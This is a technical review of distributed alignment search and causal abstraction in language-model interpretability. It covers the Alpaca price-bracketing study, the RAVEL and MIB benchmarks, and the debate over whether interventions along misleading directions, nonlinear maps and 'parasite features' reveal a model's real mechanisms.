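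The swap now mixes the two activations according to these weights:

$$\tilde h_b=Q^\top\Big[\Big(1-\sum_j M_j\Big)\odot Qh_b+\sum_j M_j\odot Qh_{s_j}\Big]$$

Here $Q$ is the rotation, $h_b$ is the activation on the base input, $h_{s_j}$ is the activation on the source input for variable $j$, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. At coordinate 250 in the example, the result is 73 percent source and 27 percent base. Training adjusts the rotation and the boundaries together to minimise

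$$-\sum_{(b,s)}\log p\big(\mathcal{A}_{X\leftarrow X(s)}(b)\,\big|\,\tilde h_b\big)$$

This is the usual cross-entropy loss, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns, after the swap, to the answer the algorithm predicts. If taking more of the source just beyond coordinate 300 would increase $p$, the gradient moves the boundary outwards.

The temperature falls from 50 to 0.1 during training. At first the edges are so gradual that coordinates far from a boundary can still influence it, but by the end nearly all the weights are close to 0 or 1. For evaluation, Wu and colleagues set every weight to exactly 0 or 1, so the reported scores come from ordinary swaps of a definite subspace. Sometimes the boundaries close until nothing is left between them, which means the search found no useful subspace for the variable at that layer and position.

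The published loss has no term that favours small subspaces, but the code in *Boundless DAS* (Wu, 2023), a tutorial that reruns part of the study, adds a penalty on the boundaries. If the original runs also used this penalty, it partly explains why the subspaces were small.

### Four programs for one task

For the price task, with bounds 2.50 to 7.50 dollars apart, Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms, each of which gives the right answer on every input:

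- **Left boundary.** One variable records whether the price is above the lower bound. The comparison with the upper bound happens in the final step.
- **Left and right boundary.** Two variables record the results of the two comparisons.
- **Mid-point distance.** This program checks how far the price is from the midpoint of the bounds. The search looks only for the midpoint itself.
- **Bracket identity.** One variable holds both bounds, and all the comparing happens in the final step.

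The two boundary programs are compatible, like the first two algorithms in the equality experiment, so the meaningful comparison is between the boundary programs and the other two.

They ran the search at seven of Alpaca's 32 layers (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30) and at every token from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. They also ran it on the token just before the price, as a control. Alpaca cannot have compared the price with anything by then, so an alignment for either comparison should fail.

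Each search trained a 4,096-by-4,096 rotation matrix on 20,000 examples, and the researchers scored it on a separate set of 1,000. They ran each search from three random starting points and reported the best result, because gradient descent can get stuck and they wanted to know how good an alignment could be. The experiments took about two weeks in total on 16 A100 processors.

Alpaca answers 85 percent of the price prompts correctly, which may seem low for such an easy task. Wu and colleagues had looked for alternatives in mathematics, logic, coding and question answering, using Vicuna and several other open models, but they mostly failed to find a task that needed an intermediate step and that models of this size could do well.

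### Two comparisons

The measure is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which Alpaca gives the answer the program predicts. As a baseline, the researchers replaced the learned rotation with a random one. The baseline is higher for the last two programs because swapping their variables changes the predicted answer less often. The final column, calculated from the others, shows how far IIA is from the baseline, as a share of the gap between the baseline and Alpaca's accuracy of 0.85.

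| Program | Highest IIA | Baseline (approx.) | Share of the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left boundary | 0.90 | 0.50 | 114% |
| Left and right boundary | 0.86 | 0.50 | 103% |
| Mid-point distance | 0.70 | 0.60 | 40% |
| Bracket identity | 0.72 | 0.60 | 48% |

Both boundary programs predict the effect of a swap at least as often as Alpaca gets the task right. IIA can exceed task accuracy because a swap sometimes replaces an activation that would have led to a mistake. Each program's score is its highest over all layers, positions and starting points, so all the scores are slightly inflated. But with 1,000 test examples, the chance error in one score is only about one percentage point, so choosing the highest score can't explain a gap of 14 points or more between the boundary programs and the others.

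For the boundary programs, the high scores form two clusters, one in the early layers around the price and one in the late layers at the final token. Elsewhere the scores are close to the baseline. Near the price, swapping works best around layer 10 at token position 75, shortly after the price. It works less well at earlier tokens and much less well at positions 76 to 79. Wu and colleagues conclude that Alpaca has finished both comparisons by about layer 10 and later copies the results to the final token, where it produces the answer. For the mid-point and bracket programs, the scores are somewhat above the baseline everywhere and don't show this pattern.

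At layer 10 and position 75, the program with both boundaries scores 0.83, while a random rotation with the same boundaries between variables scores 0.53. The result therefore depends on the directions the search found as well as the number of coordinates the swap replaces.

In the successful runs from a sample of 100, each variable's subspace shrank to 5 to 10 percent of the activation space while IIA stayed stable. That is still 200 to 400 dimensions for a variable with only two values, which a single direction could represent. The subspace may therefore hold more than the yes or no, such as how far the price is from the bound. In BERT, Geiger and colleagues had trained a second rotation inside the first and found that a subspace for "one word entails the other" actually held the two words. The Alpaca study does not include that check.

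The tutorial reproduces the left-boundary result with less compute. Wu trained on 8,000 pairs for about 23 minutes and got an IIA of 0.96 on held-out pairs at layer 15 and token position 80. The model answered 92 percent of the tutorial's price prompts correctly, compared with 85 percent in the paper. The tutorial does not explain the difference.

### New bounds, new words and wrong answers

A rotation with 16.8 million adjustable numbers could learn something that works only on prompts like those in its training data, so Wu and colleagues tested their alignments on changed prompts. They calculated the highest IIA and how closely the scores across layers and positions correlated with those in the main experiment. The new-bounds test uses the left-boundary program, and the others use the program with both boundaries.

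| Prompts | Task accuracy | Highest IIA | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bounds, 5.49 to 8.49 (used in training) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| New bounds, 2.51 to 5.51 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Irrelevant sentence added at the start | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| "True" and "False" instead of "Yes" and "No" | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets right | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Only prompts that Alpaca gets wrong | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.84 |

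The new-bounds test is the most convincing. When every training prompt has a lower bound of 5.49, a search could succeed by finding a direction that separates prices above 5.49 from prices below it. That direction would wrongly classify 4.00 as too low under the new bounds, where it is in range. The learned alignment works equally well with the old and new bounds, so it seems to reflect a comparison with whichever bound is in the prompt.

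GPT-4 produced the 20 irrelevant sentences, including "Pigeons love rooftop cinema nights." They also push the price later in the prompt, so the alignment does not depend on one exact position.

When the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "True" and "False", the alignment transferred well at most places but failed in the top layers at the final token. Leaving out the top three layers at that token raised the correlation from 0.87 to 0.92. This would be expected if Alpaca computes whether the price is in range before it selects the answer word. A swap in the last layers also transfers the choice between "Yes" and "No", which doesn't produce the right word when the answer should be "True".

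The results on prompts that Alpaca gets wrong are harder to interpret. Its accuracy on these prompts is zero by design, but swaps still produced the predicted answer up to 71 percent of the time, in much the same places as before. Wu and colleagues suggest that Alpaca uses the same mechanism on these prompts and narrowly misses the right answer. That would make sense if most mistakes involve prices close to a bound, but they don't report whether this is so.

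### A model with random weights

The paper's reviewers asked whether IIA was a trustworthy measure. In response, Wu and colleagues ran Boundless DAS on the first layer of a LLaMA 7B model with random weights, which could not do the task. IIA ranged from 0 to 69 percent, depending on the token. Always giving the more common answer would have scored 66 percent.

Where the score was near this level, the search had found a subspace that made the random network output "yes" or "no" but didn't distinguish between the two. The researchers could just as well find one that made it output "dog" or "give". So a search with this much freedom can create behaviour that the network doesn't otherwise have. Geiger and colleagues had seen the same thing in small random networks with very large hidden layers, and Wu and colleagues expect it to be more common in large models.

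The random network's IIA fell to zero on every robustness test, and also when the learned rotation was applied to a second LLaMA with different random weights. Alpaca's alignments barely changed on the same tests. This contrast is the best reason to believe the result, and it also means that an IIA score from a single set of prompts would have been weak evidence. The comparison would be stronger if it covered the middle layers, since the main result is at layer 10.

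### Limits of the result

Wu and colleagues write in their introduction that Alpaca achieves "near-perfect" performance because it implements a simple algorithm. But an accuracy of 85 percent means about one mistake in every seven prompts, so "near-perfect" fits only the tests with fixed bounds, where Alpaca was right about 95 percent of the time. The proposed algorithm never makes mistakes, so it can't explain Alpaca's, and as they acknowledge later in the paper, a network that makes mistakes can only partly support such an algorithm. A perfect IIA would establish that the algorithm is a correct description, though perhaps not the only one. Scores of 0.86 and 0.90 are evidence of an approximate match.

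The study also covers only one kind of comparison. Alpaca's users asked it to write letters and explain concepts, and nobody can diagram an algorithm for those requests with four boxes and a few arrows. Stanford's *Scaling interpretability with LLMs* (2023), a web page introducing the work, lists as a limitation that the candidate algorithm must be known in advance, which it calls unrealistic in many applications. It proposes having GPT-4 or a human expert repeatedly suggest and revise candidates.

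Failing to find a variable doesn't prove that it is absent, as both the paper and the web page state. Alpaca might represent a midpoint in a nonlinear way that no rotation can isolate, or at a place that the search did not cover. The search started only one token before the price, but the bounds come earlier in the prompt. Alpaca could calculate their midpoint at those earlier tokens, and later attention heads could retrieve it directly. The case against the midpoint program therefore depends mainly on the success of the boundary programs, which predict effects that the midpoint program doesn't.

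The study also does not show that instruction tuning contributed to the result. The only comparison model is the LLaMA with random weights. Wu and colleagues did not test the pretrained LLaMA that Stanford tuned to make Alpaca, although its weights were available and its activations have the same size. The model may have already learned to compare two prices during pretraining, and instruction tuning might only have trained it to use that ability when asked.

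The method can handle larger models, but the size of the rotation limits how many tokens it can align with a variable at once. For BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, the rotation at one token would have about 205 million entries, which fits on one processor. Aligning a variable with ten of Alpaca's tokens at once would take a rotation with more than 1.6 billion entries, too many for an A100 in 2023.

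### A shared library

In 2023 most groups wrote their own code for each intervention experiment, which made it hard for others to repeat the work. *pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) describes a Python library that handles activation patching, added vectors, probes and several forms of DAS, including Boundless DAS. A researcher specifies the layer, component and kind of change in a short configuration file, and can share it with any learned rotation. The library also works on recurrent networks, where the same component runs many times. It reproduces the causal-tracing result of Meng and colleagues on GPT-2 XL in about 20 lines of code.

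One example in the paper compares DAS with a linear probe on the same activations from Pythia 6.9B. Given a prompt such as "Sarah walked because", the model should continue with "she". The probe can read the pronoun's gender with 100 percent accuracy at nearly every layer and token. DAS, limited to a single direction, finds a working swap at far fewer of these locations, much as in the 2021 study of BERT.

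### Separating a city's country from its language

The price task has only one question, so a swap that also disturbed something unrelated could still get a perfect score. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark to detect such side effects. It covers five kinds of entity, such as cities and Nobel laureates, each with several attributes. A city's attributes include its country, continent and language.

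A method has to find a feature for one attribute, say the continent. The test takes a prompt about Paris and replaces that feature with its value from a prompt about Tokyo. If the prompt asks for the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia. If it asks for the language, the answer should still be French. *Cause* is the share of prompts about the chosen attribute on which the answer changes as it should, and *Iso* is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer stays the same. The final score is their average:

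$$\text{Disentangle}=\tfrac12(\text{Cause}+\text{Iso})$$

The results below are percentages for Llama 2 7B. Each method was tested on entities and on prompt wordings that were not in its training data.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| Principal components | 39.5 | 39.1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
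| Learned choice of neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| DAS trained on both goals | 60.1 | 65.6 |

DAS scores highest, but the results are less impressive given how the score is defined. A swap that changed nothing would score about 50, because it would leave every other attribute intact, for an Iso of 100 percent, and have a Cause near zero. Ordinary DAS scores about seven points higher than this, and several methods score lower.

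The method in the last row of the table adds the Iso goal to the training loss, so it also searches for a subspace that leaves the other attributes unchanged. This helps because ordinary DAS doesn't penalize side effects that its training pairs don't test for. For example, intervening on the subspaces it found for other city attributes also changed the continent and the time zone. Some pairs of attributes stayed entangled even with the extra training, particularly country with language and latitude with longitude. All five supervised methods had trouble with the same pairs, so the difficulty probably lies in how Llama 2 represents them. It may not be possible to change a city's country inside the model without also changing its language.

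### DAS against other methods

*MIB*, a benchmark for mechanistic interpretability (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares methods on more models and tasks. One half is about circuits, and the other is about finding a given causal variable. The table below shows the results of the second half for Llama 3.1 8B. Each entry is the IIA in percent, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses.

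| Variable | DAS | Chosen neurons | Chosen autoencoder features | Whole activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice: position of the right option | 77 (91) | 66 (73) | 58 (65) | 46 (68) |
| Multiple choice: letter of the answer | 94 (100) | 86 (100) | 80 (99) | 77 (100) |
| City: continent | 75 (83) | 68 (80) | 64 (72) | 53 (62) |
| City: country | 58 (64) | 53 (59) | 50 (57) | 47 (53) |
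| Addition: whether to carry the one | 54 (65) | 47 (58) | 38 (55) | 35 (45) |

The multiple-choice test separates the position of the right answer from its letter, which are easy to confuse. Suppose the right answer is the second option in the base question and the fourth in the source question, and the two questions label their options with different letters. Swapping in the source question's position should make the model output the letter that the base question gives to its fourth option, while swapping in the source question's letter should make it output that letter. Lieberum and colleagues tried to separate the two variables in Chinchilla in 2023, with mixed success. DAS separates them well at many layers of Llama 3.1.

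Mueller and colleagues point out that DAS has an advantage in this comparison. It is the only one of these methods that builds its features by training on the causal model's predictions, and it optimizes the same quantity that the benchmark measures. The others use the predictions only to choose among ready-made features. It is more surprising that autoencoder features did no better than single neurons.

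The clearest failure was the search for a carry variable. When people add 17 and 25, they carry a one because 7 and 5 make more than 9, so a researcher would naturally look for the same step in a model. DAS had little success finding it in Llama 3.1 and none in Gemma 2, where every method scored at chance. Mueller and colleagues suggest that the models may have no such variable or may represent it nonlinearly.

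Later that year, a public competition based on the benchmark included nonlinear versions of DAS. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team entered this part of the competition. For Llama 3.1, the team raised the average IIA from 58 to 70 percent for a city's country and from 75 to 84 percent for its continent. A version that added only a simple squashing function did about as well as one with a small neural network. The simpler version did not solve the carry problem, scoring 53 percent, and the team submitted no result for the other. Arad and colleagues warn that a flexible enough map may itself learn the variable instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

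### Months after August

*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) offers one possible reason why nobody could find the carry variable. The researchers studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as which month is six months after August. The model represents the months in a circle, so one might expect it to find the answer by moving six steps around it.

They used DAS to look for three variables (the starting month, the number of months to add, and the resulting month) at each stage of the computation. At the last token, swapping the starting month worked almost perfectly just before the MLP in layer 18, and IIA fell by about 80 points just after it. Swapping the result began to work at the same place. The pattern was nearly identical for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums, although they trained separate rotations for each task. This suggested that one mechanism in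 layer 18 does the adding for all of these tasks.

Feucht and colleagues tested this by patching between tasks. When they inserted the result from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February", the month that corresponds to 14. When they inserted the result for six months after August into an addition prompt, the model output 14 rather than 2. It therefore seems to add first and then convert the sum to a month. In over 60 percent of cases, the output was the predicted sum or, oddly, that sum plus 100. Llama often computed the right sum even when its answer was wrong, so some of its mistakes with months happen during the conversion.

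Llama represents the sum in an unusual format, as positions on several circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers, and 28 neurons in layer 18 do much of the computation. A model that adds this way may not need a separate variable for carrying the one. DAS could show where the sum was, but finding its format took probes, steering and a study of individual neurons. The researchers still chose the size of the subspace by trying values up to 8 or 16, so the original version of DAS has remained in use where a small subspace is enough.

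### Grammar in fifteen languages

An alignment learned on one set of prompts is more believable if it works on very different ones. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models*, Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues (2026) went further than the Alpaca study by testing alignments in other languages. For example, they used DAS to learn a direction for the choice between "is" and "are" after "the man near the cabinet" or "the men near the cabinet", then applied it to Italian or Bulgarian sentences. Their study covers three grammatical constructions, fifteen languages and four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters.

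Boguraev and colleagues allowed only one dimension and 100 short training steps, which leaves far less room for overfitting than Alpaca's rotation. They ran two controls. In one, they replaced the grammatical answers with unrelated words, so that the swap should have no effect. In the other, they applied each direction to a different construction. The directions transferred between languages significantly better than to either control, and transfer was stronger between languages with similar grammar. The researchers measured changes in the odds of the two answers instead of IIA, so their results can't be compared directly with the Alpaca scores.

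### Pronouns in instruction-tuned models

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (Trinley, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the Alpaca study. It applies Boundless DAS to instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families. In the task, a text introduces a technician who uses "they" and then mentions a customer who uses "she". The model has to choose a pronoun for the technician in a later sentence. It could retrieve the technician's pronoun from the text ("they"), repeat the most recent pronoun ("she"), or follow the stereotype for the occupation ("he").

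They searched six models and found a subspace for each of the three mechanisms in every model, with best scores between 0.60 and 1.00. No mechanism was strongest in all the models. When they applied each learned rotation to data designed to isolate another mechanism, the rotations for memory and stereotype tended to succeed and fail together, while the one for recency behaved differently. This is more complicated than Alpaca's two comparisons. They were looking for several algorithms in the same model, and a good score for one didn't rule out the others.

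Trinley and colleagues then combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula to predict the probabilities that ten models assign to each pronoun. They report that the combination accounts for 91 to 99.5 percent of the models' behaviour. These figures measure how similar the predicted probabilities are to the actual ones, not the share of answers explained. The measure is lenient, since a formula with only the memory mechanism reached at least 0.86 in nine of the ten models, even though the researchers conclude that this mechanism contributes little.

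Their experiments on attention heads give more direct evidence that the mechanisms compete. In Qwen 2.5 7B, switching off a single head that copies recent pronouns raised accuracy from 46 to 90 percent on 50 test prompts. The model could evidently keep track of the technician's pronoun, but its tendency to repeat the latest pronoun often overrode this.

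## Whether a successful intervention reveals the model's own mechanism

A high interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) means that interventions usually change a network's output as a proposed algorithm predicts, but the network may ordinarily reach its answers in some other way. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how this can happen when researchers swap activations along a single direction. The misleading direction in the paper combines two others. Activations vary between inputs along the first, which has no effect on the output. The second affects the output, but activations along it are normally the same for every input.

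### A toy network with three hidden values

For an input $x$, the network in their example computes the hidden values $(x,\,0,\,x)$ and multiplies them by the output weights $(0,\,2,\,1)$. The output is $0\cdot x+2\cdot 0+1\cdot x=x$, so the network repeats its input. The third hidden value carries the input to the output. The first also equals the input but has an output weight of zero, and the second has an output weight of 2 but is always zero.

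Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Copying the third value from the source gives $(1,0,5)$ and an output of 5, as it should. Copying the first gives $(5,0,1)$, and the output stays at 1. Copying the second changes nothing, because it is zero in both runs. But a swap along the direction halfway between the first two, $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, gives

$$\tilde h=h_b+\big(v^\top(h_s-h_b)\big)\,v=(1,0,1)+(2,2,0)=(3,2,1)$$

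and the output is $0\cdot3+2\cdot2+1\cdot1=5$. The two inputs differ by 4 in the first value, and the swap adds half of that difference to the second value, where the weight of 2 makes up for the halving. Anyone who looked only at the output would conclude that $v$ carries the input. The third value, which really does carry it, is still 1.

### A quiet MLP layer in GPT-2 Small

The hidden neurons of a transformer's MLP layer are a likely place for such mixtures. GPT-2 Small has 3,072 of them per layer, and an output matrix maps them to the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space therefore have no effect on later computation. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the dimensions orthogonal to them form its row space.

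Makelov and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small's circuit for the indirect-object task. The layer 8 MLP seems to contribute little to this circuit, though it sits between the heads that pass on the position of the repeated name and the name movers that use it. Using distributed alignment search (DAS), they found one direction for name position in this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream just after the layer. They then tested swaps along each direction on sentences with new names, objects and templates. The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name, measured as a logit difference. At 100 percent the preference is gone, and above that the model tends to prefer the wrong name, which is the goal of the swap.

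| What they swapped | Fall in logit difference | IIA |
|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons: direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP neurons: its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP neurons: its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| MLP neurons: whole activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: direction found by DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: the part name movers can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
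| Residual stream: whole activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Swapping the entire MLP activation slightly increases GPT-2 Small's preference for the right name, but swapping one direction inside it cuts that preference by almost half. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't affect anything by itself, eliminates most of that effect. By contrast, the residual-stream direction works nearly as well when restricted to the part that can affect the name movers' queries. Its cosine similarity with the direction to which their attention is most sensitive is 0.78, compared with about 0.03 expected for random directions.

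Makelov and colleagues think it possible but unlikely that the MLP contains two useful subspaces whose effects normally cancel. They found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random matrices, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned. They also expect to find such a direction in every MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream, because the layer's input already contains the information and its output matrix can write in almost any direction. It would be odd if all of those layers contributed to the task and then cancelled their own effects.

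Their second case is factual recall in GPT-2 XL, where a swap along one direction could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again vanished when they used only the row-space part or the whole MLP activation. They also showed that in layers 20 to 35, the fact-editing method ROME is nearly equivalent to an intervention along a single direction. Without its null-space part, that intervention hardly raises the probability of the new answer. This would explain why Hase and colleagues could edit facts in layers where tracing did not find them.

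### The reply from the developers of DAS

Several of the people behind DAS and the Alpaca study answered within weeks. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about how networks represent things. (Relations were evidently good, since Geiger is also an author of the 2024 conference version of the paper he was replying to.)

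Their main objection is to the test that compares a direction with its row-space part. They apply it to $(0,0,1)$ in the toy network, which is plainly the right direction. It splits into a null-space part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a row-space part, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Swapping along the full direction gives 5, but swapping with the row-space part gives

$$1+\big[(4,0,4)\cdot(0,0.4,0.2)\big]\big[(0,0.4,0.2)\cdot(0,2,1)\big]=1+0.8\cdot1=1.8$$

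Most of the effect is gone, so the test condemns the right direction.

The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the row-space part at its original length, about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define their test as a swap along the line this part spans, which means first scaling it to length one. The output is then 5, with no loss. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also gives 5 after scaling, because the row space here is a single line and every direction's row-space part lies on it. Without scaling, the misleading direction gives 2.6 and the right one 1.8. The test therefore either passes both or scores the wrong one higher, so Wu and colleagues are correct that it fails in this example, though not quite for the reason they give. They are also right that a good direction will usually have a null-space part, since activations vary along null-space directions as well as others.

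The two groups also disagree about what counts as the real structure. Makelov and colleagues admit that one could rotate the toy network's hidden layer so that the misleading direction looked as genuine as the third value does now. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix an MLP layer with the part of the residual stream that bypasses it. They think the boundaries between components matter because attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work. Someone who doesn't share this view has less reason to call the direction misleading.

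The reply is more convincing about the experiments. No swap in the MLP had an IIA above 4.2 percent, whereas GPT-2 gets 91.6 percent of these sentences right, and Wu and colleagues would have concluded that DAS had found nothing there. They warn that the fall in logit difference can look impressive when nothing has happened. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers it to 0.5025, the logit difference has halved. The change here is much larger, though. The average logit difference in these sentences is 3.5, or odds of 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7 percent would bring the odds down to between 6 and 7 to 1. IIA also misses partial contributions. When Wu and colleagues searched each head in layer 8 separately, they got an IIA of 0 percent for every one, including the two that mattered most when they left heads out of a joint search.

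Their criticism of the factual-recall experiment is harder to answer. Each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts, so it only had to make the model return the source's answer for that pair. DAS has one adjustable parameter for each dimension of the activation, and more for a larger subspace, so it needs many training examples and a separate test set.

Makelov and colleagues showed that a swap can change a real model's output through a route the model doesn't normally use, and that this can't be detected from the output alone. Wu and colleagues showed that a null-space component doesn't prove the swap used such a route. Neither paper includes a case where a misleading direction in a language model also achieved a high IIA on new examples. Such a case would have been much more worrying, and no one produced one until 2026.

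### Any algorithm, any network

So far the alignment map, which re-expresses activations before a swap, has been a rotation. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function, and proved that it can then match any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network. The proof covers swaps between real inputs, and it makes five assumptions:

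- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- No layer gives two different inputs the same activation.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These conditions are fairly easy to meet. Ignoring rounding, the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random initial weights. The third can fail in theory because of how the output layer works, but language models seem able to produce nearly every token in their vocabulary.

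Intuitively, the result holds because every layer still contains the whole input in some form, and every answer is reachable from every layer. A map with no limit on its complexity can therefore pair each combination of values that a swap might create with an activation that leads to the predicted answer. On the price task, one such map would fit the program that compares the price with each bound, and another would fit the program that uses the midpoint. Both could score perfectly without contradiction, because each map defines its own swaps.

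Proving that a map exists doesn't show that it can be learned from data, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such maps. For non-linear maps they used reversible neural networks, which can turn a swapped activation back into an ordinary one. They began with the small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are alike. With a linear map, IIA dropped sharply by the third layer, as it had in the original DAS study, but with a non-linear map it was nearly perfect in every layer. The drop therefore depends on the kind of map, although it had seemed to show where the network combines its two comparisons.

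They then tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task, using an algorithm with one variable for the order of the names. With a non-linear map, IIA reached 100 percent on randomly initialised models of every size. These models can't do the task, so the fifth assumption of the theorem doesn't hold for them. The largest model's accuracy began to rise only around step 3,000 of training, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA from the start. With linear maps, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's performance.

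That last result might suggest that linear maps are the right choice, an intuition that Sutter and colleagues share but say they can't justify formally. The dilemma in their title is that linear maps may miss variables that a network represents in some other way, while unrestricted maps fit everything, and there is no principled way to choose a restriction in between. Researchers had the same argument about probes a few years earlier.

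A further experiment suggests that testing with new names could help address this problem. When the test sentences contained names that had not appeared in training, the non-linear map failed and IIA was low. The maps with perfect scores had worked on new sentences, but only with names seen in training.

### Which maps should count

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem. They are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm if some map, however strange, gives perfect control over the network in the algorithm's terms. They restrict what counts as an explanation rather than what counts as implementation.

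In one of their examples, the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects both match or both differ. The usual algorithm checks whether the first pair matches ($B_1$), checks whether the second does ($B_2$), and compares the results. A different circuit could compute whether the first pair matches ($D_1$) and compute the final answer ($D_2$) directly from all four objects, without checking the second pair by itself. Because $D_1$ and $D_2$ are equal exactly when the second pair matches, a map can still define $B_2$ as "$D_1$ equals $D_2$". Changing $B_1$ while keeping $B_2$ fixed then changes $D_2$ too, and the output flips as the usual algorithm predicts, even though most people would hesitate to say that this circuit compares the second pair.

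Geiger and colleagues trace the hesitation to what people want from an explanation, which is to know what a system will do with inputs they haven't tried, or after more training. If a child uses the usual algorithm to judge pairs of shapes and faces, the child should also be able to judge pairs of arrows. A failure would suggest that the first explanation was wrong or too broad. A convoluted map gives no reason to expect such transfer. Geiger and colleagues cite 2025 work by Huang and others in which variables found with linear maps helped predict how a model would do on altered tasks, such as the price task with amounts in Turkish lira.

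This seems the right standard, since it replaces an argument about which maps are natural with something researchers can measure. But there is still no general rule, because Geiger and colleagues expect the best class of maps to differ between tasks and between kinds of system. They also find it somewhat reassuring that the extreme maps are hard to learn, and say that even multi-layered reversible networks could not learn them. That is true of one algorithm in the equality experiment, where IIA stayed near 50 percent, but it doesn't fit the 100 percent on random Pythia models.

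### Parasite features

Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) found in *Parasite Features* that a linear map and a good score on new examples aren't enough to show that an intervention has revealed the model's own mechanism. The paper opens with a rule that no English speaker follows, in which the subject's gender determines whether the verb is singular or plural, as in "the man next to the counter is" but "the woman next to the counter are". A competent language model doesn't follow this rule either, so a search for a variable linking gender to verb number ought to fail.

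To see why it may succeed, suppose we add one neuron to an ordinary model. The neuron is −1 for masculine subjects and +1 for feminine ones, and it has no outgoing connections, so the new model behaves exactly like the old one. A direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that joins the two can use the difference in gender to push the verb towards the plural. The extra neuron isn't necessary in real models, because they already represent gender for other purposes. The paper calls the result a parasite feature.

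Whether this works depends on the map. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation encodes gender as −1 or +1, and the second makes the verb plural when it is above zero. Both subjects are singular, with the base at $(-1,-2)$ and the source at $(1,-2)$. A swap along one direction at an angle $\theta$ to the gender axis changes the second coordinate by $2\cos\theta\sin\theta$, which is at most 1, at 45 degrees. That leaves the coordinate at −1 and the verb singular. With a rotation, a swap measures the difference and adds it back along the same direction, so at most half of the difference in gender can end up in the verb coordinate. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues was at this limit, with a difference of 4 and a change of 2.

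A general linear map has no such limit. Its swaps have the form

$$\tilde h_b=h_b+\big(r^\top(h_s-h_b)\big)\,w,\qquad r^\top w=1$$

where $r$ is the direction along which the swap measures the difference and $w$ is the direction along which it adds it. With $r=(1,0)$ and $w=(1,2)$, the base becomes $(-1,-2)+2\,(1,2)=(1,2)$, and the verb is plural. Sutter and colleagues prove that a linear map of this kind exists whenever the inputs form two well-separated groups along one direction and another direction controls the output. They have a similar proof for rotations, but it needs stricter conditions.

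In their experiments, they used maps only slightly more flexible than a rotation. They rotated the whole activation, applied an invertible linear map to the first two coordinates, and then swapped the first coordinate. In Pythia 1B, this gave gender strong control over the verb in sentences held out from training. Plain rotations had some effect but did not produce the behaviour consistently. They ran all of these searches in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had thought misleading directions were less likely.

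Nobody would seriously propose the gender rule, so finding it in the model does no harm. The risk is greater with addition, because a model that adds 27 and 64 might well have a variable for carrying the one. Researchers had looked for this variable in Llama 3.1 8B with rotations and failed to find it, but a search with slightly more flexible maps succeeded. Replacing the carry in 27 + 64 with the value from 18 + 11, which has no carry, changes the answer from 91 to 81, as the textbook method predicts.

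The paper gives two reasons not to believe it. Llama gets 99.1 percent of such sums right, and deleting the two-dimensional subspace that the map had found lowered this only to 98.8 percent. Deleting random subspaces of the same size left it at about 99.1. Other parts of a model can make up for a deletion, so this evidence is good but not decisive. The second reason is more convincing. Sutter and colleagues used the same kind of map to make the carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 10, and it succeeded at least 96.6 percent of the time for every number. Carrying the one should not change a sum by 7. If the method finds a variable that does this as easily as it finds the real one, its success is not evidence that the model uses the real one.

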